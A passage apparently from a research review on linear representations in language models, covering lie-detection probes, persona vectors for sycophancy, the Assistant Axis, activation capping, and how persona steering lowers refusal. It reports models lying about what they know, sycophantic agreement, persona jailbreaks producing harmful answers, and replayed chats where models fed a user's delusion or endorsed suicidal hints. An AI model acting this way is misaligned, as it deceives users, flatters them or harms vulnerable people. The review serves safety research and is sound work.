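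Ying and colleagues think this shift may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. Their only evidence is that the shift and the increase in flattery occur together. Post-training also teaches a model to take a user's stated expertise into account, which could produce the same shift without any increase in lying.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

A model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying if it does know. An honest model would use the same words, so such denials are a hard test of whether a truth direction detects lies.

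In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to avoid the quirks of particular datasets by deriving directions from role play. They had models of 3 and 8 billion parameters play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. Probes trained on a few directions from these roles transferred between datasets better than probes trained on full activations.

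In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues rebuilt the direction from honest to deceptive roles in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on hazardous questions whose answers the model denied knowing, though it had shown elsewhere that it knew them. At an early layer the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Adding roles that feign ignorance raised the score, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of denials. When replies had identical text, no role-based direction did better than random ones at Llama's middle layer.

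They then built a direction for knowledge instead. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each one they wrote the same reply for the model, denying that it knew the answer. The difference in means between the two groups separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. Part of this separation may come from the questions, because a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The direction also represents knowing an answer, so it indicates a lie only when the model denies knowing it.

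Hollinsworth and colleagues got a much stronger result with a much larger probe. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Its training data covered 28 families of falsehoods and included neither model, so it probably did not just recognise which model was speaking. But the probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens at six layers, so its success provides little evidence about whether one direction holds the information.

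### True according to whom?

Role play makes it harder to say what a model believes. A model can explain that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it while playing a medieval astronomer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) leaves open whether any beliefs would belong to the model as it runs in one conversation or to a persona it adopts. For probes, the practical question is whether the truth direction tracks what the persona would call true.

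Role play can reverse how a truth direction ranks right and wrong answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about basic facts and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, the wrong answers now lay further towards the "factual" end of the probe's direction than the right ones.

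The probe may have only learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new one that included opposite-day questions, labelled by the real facts. The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers about chakras above right ones, while general science questions were largely unaffected. Gemma had not written any of this conversation, and replaying the script was enough to cause the reversal. In another script, two models argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's output switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

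Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change with the role the model is playing, while its knowledge stays the same. The alternating argument supports this view, since the model's knowledge is unlikely to change with every turn. The chakra conversation is better evidence than the consciousness ones, because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, and their 4B model showed little change.

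*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. The model stayed in character, but the truth probe still scored these claims as mostly false. Training the model on examples of a character's speech raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. A deeper form of character training raised them by 0.12.

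The two studies differ in model, probe and length of role play, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The placement of the text probably doesn't explain it. Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message but got similar results when they moved them to the model's reply.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a partial way out. They collected replies from three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a Party member from *1984*, along with the replies of the ordinary assistant to the same questions. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say, whatever the character believes. Most earlier probes seemed to pass. But every false reply followed a character prompt and every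 true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the character prompt.

Another test checked whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. An instruction requires the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the correct answer always violates the instruction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

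| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

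The first three probes rank obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. Of these, only the probe trained on plain facts keeps most of its accuracy when both replies follow the character prompt. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included orders to answer wrongly, so obeying did not always mean answering truthfully, and its perfect score on the obedience test is expected. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained none of these characters. The probe is linear, so in these short exchanges a single direction tracks the assistant's usual beliefs while the model plays someone else.

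A truth direction may not hold up in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues' probe still flipped after several turns, even though they had also trained it on reversed answers. Von Klinski and colleagues used only single questions, and they suggest testing gradual drift into a persona next.

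## Are traits such as sycophancy single directions?

A persona vector is an activation direction meant to isolate one character trait, such as humour, rudeness or sycophancy. Researchers can make one for almost any trait they can describe in a sentence, and adding it to a model's activations often brings the trait out. That doesn't establish whether the model represents the trait as a single direction. Sycophancy is the best test case because several groups have tried to separate it into components.

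### Making a persona vector

The recipe needs little more than the name of a trait, since other language models do most of the work. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) and *Persona Matters* (2026) follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model writes a one-sentence description of the trait, five pairs of contrasting system prompts and a scoring rubric. For sycophancy, one prompt in a pair might order the model to agree with everything the user says, and the other to correct the user's mistakes.
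2. The model under study answers about 20 questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under each of the ten prompts. This gives 200 responses.
3. A judge, often GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Researchers discard incoherent responses and those that don't do what their prompt asked. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a response to a trait prompt had to score above 50 for the trait, and a response to an opposing prompt below 50.
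4. For each remaining response, the researchers average the activations at one layer over the response's tokens, leaving out the prompt and the question.
5. The persona vector is the difference in means between the responses that show the trait and those that do not.

The recipe fails if the model won't produce examples of the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied it to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They could not make an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil responses.

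The vector may also partly reflect the instructions in the system prompts rather than the trait itself, because those prompts are still in the model's context while it responds. A fairer test is to add the vector without prompting for the trait. Sycophancy was "steerable" by that test in both of Zeng and colleagues' models, meaning that it scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it.

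Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, so judges also score coherence. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for all but one trait, even at strengths where the model's writing was incoherent. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that steering did no harm.

### Persona vectors form early in pretraining

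If post-training created these traits, a base model would have no direction for them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character, Alex, who had the trait and asked how Alex would behave in some situation.

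Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from these early versions also steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts traits the model already represents. They found similar results in Apertus 8B, whose earliest available version was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

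In OLMo, the sycophancy vector had less effect after preference training. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured the same model's behaviour at each stage and found that agreement with users' opinions rose slightly after preference training, from 79.6% to 81.8%, and reached 93.5% after the final stage. A vector's effect is the change from the model's unsteered behaviour, so it is a poor measure of how often the model shows the trait without steering.

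Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that, across three models and three benchmarks, sycophancy had reached at least 92% of its later level before preference training began. This fits the early appearance of the vectors and is evidence against the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences.

### Agreement, correct agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. They used questions about arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only those that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user's error, such as replying 5 when the user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5." Genuine agreement is agreeing with a user who correctly says 6. Sycophantic praise is a compliment such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's answer is right.

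The direction for each behaviour was a difference in means, computed at the end of the model's reply. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25, though it rose again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout the layers.

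The researchers then removed each behaviour's subspace, which they built from its directions in nine datasets. In the later layers, this reduced detection of that behaviour to an AUROC of about 0.44 to 0.55, close to chance, while the other two behaviours remained detectable. Steering was also selective. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3 30B along the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, while the larger change in the other two averaged 1.0 point. Steering praise in Llama 3.1 8B was less selective, with corresponding changes of 38.8 and 7.9 points.

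These results are strong evidence against a single direction for both flattery and false agreement. They are weaker evidence that sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism, because two more general features could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model represents only whether a reply agrees with the user, along direction A, and whether the reply is true, along a perpendicular direction T of equal length. If all four kinds of reply are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement points along A − T, and the difference for genuine agreement points along A + T.

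| Reply | Agrees (A) | True (T) | Score on A − T | Score on A + T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct disagreement | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Incorrect disagreement | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Each direction picks out its own behaviour perfectly, and removing one leaves the other intact. Steering along A − T is selective as well. It pushes the model to agree and to say something false, which work together when the user is wrong and cancel out when the user is right. If A has length a and T has length t, the cosine similarity between the two directions is

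(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This is 1 at t = 0, before the model has computed whether the reply is true. It falls to 0 once both features are equally strong, much like the drop from 0.99 to 0.07.

If this simple account were right, an ordinary truth probe should detect sycophantic answers, but Ying and colleagues' probes mostly failed to. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation between sycophancy and honesty open.

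Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating its parts because a difference-in-means vector from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture. The examples determine which behaviour dominates. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) graded responses at seven levels of sycophancy. Flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level on a four-point scale, but conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 and was lower at the top two levels than in the middle. A vector from such data would probably represent mainly flattery.

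### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself have more than one component. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from giving in on an opinion. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the model either holds firm or accepts the claim. In the opinion conversations, the model starts neutral and either stays neutral or adopts the user's view. The table shows how well a probe for one kind detected the other, measured by AUROC.

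| Model | Factual probe on opinions | Opinion probe on facts | Probe trained on both (facts, opinions) | Cosine similarity of steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.92, 0.92 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy share most of their representation. In Llama they look distinct, and each steering vector worked much better on its own kind than on the other. But one linear probe trained on both kinds in Llama detected each as well as a specialised probe did so, as with truth, poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction.

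Baez and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama as far as possible without producing too many unclear answers. The lowest sycophancy rates with a combined vector were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. With two separate vectors, each with its own strength, they were 9% and 7%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because a search over two strengths includes settings close to the combined vector and many others. This is enough to explain the small gain on facts, but the halved rate on opinions is more convincing.

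### A sycophancy vector that also suppresses correct agreement

A vector that makes a model disagree more will appear to fix sycophancy if researchers test it only on users who are wrong. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore presents both sides of each topic to Llama 3 8B. In one conversation the user thinks cats are better than dogs, and in another the user thinks the reverse. Agreeing with both is a sign of sycophancy. On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model should agree with only one side.

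Buchan subtracted the model's average activation before it agreed from its average before it disagreed, and added the resulting vector at layer 8. Before steering, the model agreed more than 90% of the time both on the sycophantic topics and with correct statements of hard fact, such as that the Earth is round. At strength 2.0, agreement fell to 9% on the sycophantic topics but only to 72% on the factual statements.

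The difference is surprising because the vector projected almost equally onto the subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. Activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, so a vector lying mostly in the sycophantic subspace would have been a natural explanation. The two kinds of agreement also started at similar rates.

Buchan suggests that the push may grow or fade differently as the model writes its answer, or that a few attention heads may carry a distinction that is hard to see in the summed residual stream. A simpler possibility is that the model agreed at similar rates but by different margins. If the log-odds of saying "yes" are 2.6 for cats and 8 for a round Earth, the model agrees 93% and 99.97% of the time, a difference that a few dozen samples can barely detect. Lowering both log-odds by 5 gives 8% and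 95%. Buchan allows that agreeing with both sides may indicate how shallow the agreement is.

A random vector produced a gap of only 7 points between the two kinds of topic, compared with 75 for the real vector. However, the sycophancy depended on the prompt. Agreement on the same topics was 93% when the prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, but 5% under a neutral prompt. The vector also had little effect in Mistral 7B, so Buchan could not repeat the test there.

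### Unrelated vectors with similar effects

Vectors made for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. On philosophical opinions, these role vectors had on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-made sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B, although they were nearly at right angles to it.

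The Gemma result is stronger evidence because random vectors had almost no effect there. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, by widely varying amounts, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random vectors' average effect. Part of the 98% may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions and then challenged the answers. A probe on Gemma 3 4B's residual stream distinguished replies that gave in from replies that held firm with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction raised the model's accuracy after the challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%. Steering a small set of attention heads raised it to 53.6%. This supports Buchan's suggestion about heads, though simply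 telling the model to stay truthful raised accuracy to 48.1%.

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that no single vector can control sycophancy properly. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between steering strength and effect averaged −0.12 for a single vector, so steering harder often did not increase the effect. Their method, which rescales 100 to 150 dimensions, reached 0.92. But this method also rescales the rest of the activation and doesn't push the activation towards either honesty or sycophancy, so we can't infer from its success how many dimensions sycophancy has.

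### When the direction disappears under testing

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in to pushback. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers in one of four ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or making an emotional appeal. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

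In a pilot with Qwen, a difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81, but the researchers scored it on the same 52 conversations they had used to compute it. Each example pulls its group's average towards itself, so the direction separates its own training examples even if the labels are random. With 26 examples per group, noise in just 20 independent dimensions would give an AUROC of about 0.81.

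Aamir and Bin Adil propose four checks before anyone claims to have a direction for steering:

- Test the direction on questions that played no part in computing it. Holding out single conversations isn't enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.
- Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, to learn what score it gives when there is nothing to find.
- Run it on a property that the model certainly represents, to confirm that it can find a direction.
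- Set the passing score in advance. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a clear margin over the shuffled labels.

The best direction failed on new questions in both models. It scored 0.58 in Qwen, just above the range for shuffled labels, and 0.55 in Llama, within that range. As a control, the same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all, with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. This control is very easy, so it doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtler direction.

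A program that searched each reply for the correct answer missed many cases where the model gave in, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still mentions Mars. Using a language model as the judge raised the measured rate of giving in by 18 to 24 percentage points.

The negative result covers one token position, just before the reply, in two very small models. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering because the directions had failed the test, but a direction that predicts poorly can sometimes still steer. Their checks are best suited to claims about reading a trait from activations. A claim about steering also needs a comparison with random vectors and a test like Buchan's of what else the vector changes.

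### Several behaviours, or different models?

These studies could disagree because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, or because models represent the same behaviour differently. The evidence favours treating praise and agreement as separate behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same geometry in five models from three families, so it isn't peculiar to one model. It is less certain that agreement divides into further types. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma 2 produce warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding agreement. Probes separated the three types perfectly, but all three shared one dominant direction, and removing the directions for each type changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%.

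For facts and opinions, differences between models better explain the conflicting results, because Baez and colleagues used the same definitions and method on Gemma and Llama and got opposite results. They tested only two models, of different sizes, so the cause of the difference isn't clear. Other results also vary by model. Aamir and Bin Adil's Qwen model switched to a wrong answer more often after "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal (49.7% against 37.7%), while their Llama model did so less often (37.8% against 52.4%). Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering towards the roles of Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen they had to steer away from those roles.

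Results also depend on when researchers read the activations. Vennemeyer et al. and Baez et al. read them after the model had replied, when a direction can reflect what the model has just written. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply, so the direction had to predict what the model would do. This difference may explain much of the gap between near-perfect detection and almost none, but probably not all of it. Buchan also read the activations before the reply, in a larger model, and they predicted agreement on new topics with an AUROC of 0.81.

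## Is there a direction for the assistant character itself?

Each persona vector captures one trait, but the assistant is a character with many traits, and a chat model can leave that character to play a pirate or a poet. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters in each of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used it to measure and limit how far a model moves away from the assistant character.

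### A map of 275 characters

The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each model played each role under five system prompts and answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model labelled each response as fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens. Many roles yielded two vectors, one from full and one from partial role play, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

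Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space these components span "persona space".

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the researchers compared the roles' positions along it, which had correlations above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. Later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles.

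The models' default responses were not used to compute the components, yet on the first component they fell near one end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components they were much nearer the middle. The main difference between characters therefore seems to be how much each resembles the assistant. The choice of data may exaggerate this, because the partial role-play vectors come from responses in which the model still called itself an AI. Mixing these with full role-play vectors makes the set vary in how much of the assistant remains, whatever the roles are.

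Persona space also covers only part of what a model represents. Its components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects the content and grammar of the text. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for persona space promising but limited, because it comes from a single study of fairly small models.

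### Steering along the Assistant Axis

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a difference in means instead of the first component. They subtracted the average of the fully role-played vectors from the average activation of the default assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend this method for other models, where the first component may be unrelated to the assistant.

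Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. The researchers gave them 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, which the models normally play while describing themselves as AI. When steered, Qwen often made up a human biography. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. Under stronger steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

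The researchers also tested steering towards the assistant end on 1,100 jailbreaks that give the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question came without a character. Steering made harmful answers much less common. The models seldom refused outright, and usually discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer.

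The axis has an effect even in base models. Lu and colleagues steered two of these models on openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model already represented, much as it adjusts existing individual traits.

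### What a role-played character keeps of the assistant

A difference in means always gives one direction, even if the assistant differs from other characters in several separate ways. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for these separate differences in *Many Are My Names* (2026). They recorded which latents were active in Gemma 3 4B while it answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story.

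After filtering out latents that were equally active in every setting, the researchers counted those that each pair of settings shared at three layers. The assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 latents, while the assistant and the story characters shared only 1, 7 and 4. A model playing a dog therefore seems to keep much of the assistant character and add to it, while a dog in a story it writes seems largely separate from the assistant.

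The latents that bring out the assistant also differ in their effects. Amplifying some made the model stop playing its role and comment on how it would play it. Amplifying others kept the model in character but added the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help. The Assistant Axis probably averages over several such components, so it is useful for summarizing how assistant-like a response is but poor for identifying which part of the assistant has changed.

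### Drift during a conversation

A model can move away from the assistant character without being told to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and tracked the average projection of each reply onto the axis. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This held for all three models tested and all three simulated users.

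The position of a reply depended mostly on the message just before it, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual loss of character. A regression on the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for practical instructions or edits kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. In one conversation that began with a jailbreak, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back to its usual range, after which it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

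The model's earlier replies also affect its persona. In a small experiment on one conversation, in which Qwen3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored information that attention heads read from earlier tokens. They moved it towards the assistant end only at the tokens of the model's own replies, and left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. So a persona can persist partly because the model reads its own past activations.

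Models may drift more while coding than these short chats suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares 23 models from 10 organisations and reports drift during long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. One test followed the agents for up to 1,500 steps, compared with 15 turns in Lu and colleagues' chats.

Moving away from the assistant is associated with more harmful answers, but is not harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but further out, distance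 alone did not determine the outcome. The axis shows that the model has left its usual character, but gives little information about which character has replaced it. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

Adding the axis to every activation would push replies further towards the assistant even when they were already in character. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which raises the projection only when it falls below a floor t. With v for the axis scaled to length 1,

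h' = h − v·min(h·v − t, 0)

Suppose the floor t is 5 and an activation h has a projection h·v of 3. Then h·v − t is −2, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, and the rule adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the rule leaves the activation unchanged.

| Projection before | After capping with a floor of 5 | After steering by 2v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
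| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 |

The researchers tried different floors and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the model. They cut the rate of harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, general knowledge, grade-school maths and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary.)

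They also replayed a few worrying conversations with capping on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusion of having awakened a conscious AI, telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it responded more cautiously. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's hints at suicide. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

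These results make capping promising, but about 40% of the harmful answers remain. The researchers also chose the settings by their performance on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so new tests would probably give somewhat worse results. They did not report capping results for Gemma, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model. Capping also affects ordinary replies, because the best floor was close to the default assistant's average projection and many normal activations must fall below it. The benchmark scores suggest that raising these activations does little damage, at least in English.

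The floor may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise explains little of these differences. Axes from two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and correcting for this noise raises the similarity between Swahili and English only to about 0.41.

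English was also the only language in which the model's default state lay above the English floor. In the other 30 languages, capping would shift even a typical reply, with the largest shifts in the lowest-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues measured only positions along the direction here, so the effect on the quality of those replies is unknown.

The choice of axis affected steering less than these angles suggest. In nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful answers to a persona-based jailbreak only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The two axes evidently share the component that most affects this behaviour. Still, the assistant direction varies more between languages than the refusal direction, which Wang, Wang and colleagues found to be roughly parallel across languages.

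### Does refusal depend on the persona?

If changing a model's character can jailbreak it, then refusal must depend on that character in some way. Zhong and Li (2026) studied this connection in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they computed a persona vector for a compliant character and used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction. The two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

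Adding the compliant-persona vector nevertheless lowered refusal rates on 313 harmful prompts, from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. But only 42.2% of Llama's steered responses complied. Another 56.2% were degenerate, a category that covers incoherent text and partial leaks. The experiment did not include a control that added a random vector of the same length, so some of the effect may come from general disruption.

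Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes a refusal under the persona, but the persona blocks its expression in later layers. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 of Llama left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%. They consider their best evidence to be a different test, in which they added the persona vector at layer 20 and ablated its direction at one layer at a time.

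| Ablation after adding the persona vector at layer 20 | Refusal in Llama (%) | Refusal in Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona direction, layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Persona direction, layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona direction, layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona direction, layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Random direction, layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The 96.8% figure for layer 20 is the least informative, because ablating the direction there removes the vector as soon as it enters, so the model behaves almost as if no one had steered it. Ablation at layer 18 comes too early to remove anything. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Ablation at layer 22 could still undo most of the effect, but by layer 24 much of the effect in Llama had spread beyond the persona direction. These results show how quickly an added persona vector affects refusal. They don't show that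 the model's own persona controls refusal in ordinary use, because Zhong and Li did not ablate the direction in an unsteered model.

They also conclude that the persona vector can't work by cancelling the refusal direction, because the two are far from opposite. The angle alone isn't enough to rule this out, because they added the vector at three times a reference length. A cosine similarity of −0.28 therefore still subtracts 0.84 of the reference length along the refusal direction, and −0.18 subtracts 0.54. Whether that is enough to prevent a refusal depends on how far harmful requests normally project along that direction.

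Both directions were nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities between −0.12 and 0.13. Steering a model towards the assistant therefore moves it almost not at all along the refusal direction, which fits Lu and colleagues' observation that their steered models mostly redirected harmful requests and seldom refused them. Moving a model back towards the assistant character can apparently make it safer without strengthening its refusal signal.

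### A direction for what the current persona likes

Characters differ in their preferences as well as in how they speak. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether each persona has its own representation of its preferences or whether personas share one. They repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

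The researchers trained this probe only on the default assistant. They then showed Gemma 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics, each with a response that carried out the task. Under the assistant persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under a prompted evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's encoding of the text's content, ranked the harmful tasks lower under both personas, so the content of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. As with truth in some role play, the direction seems to track the current character's view.

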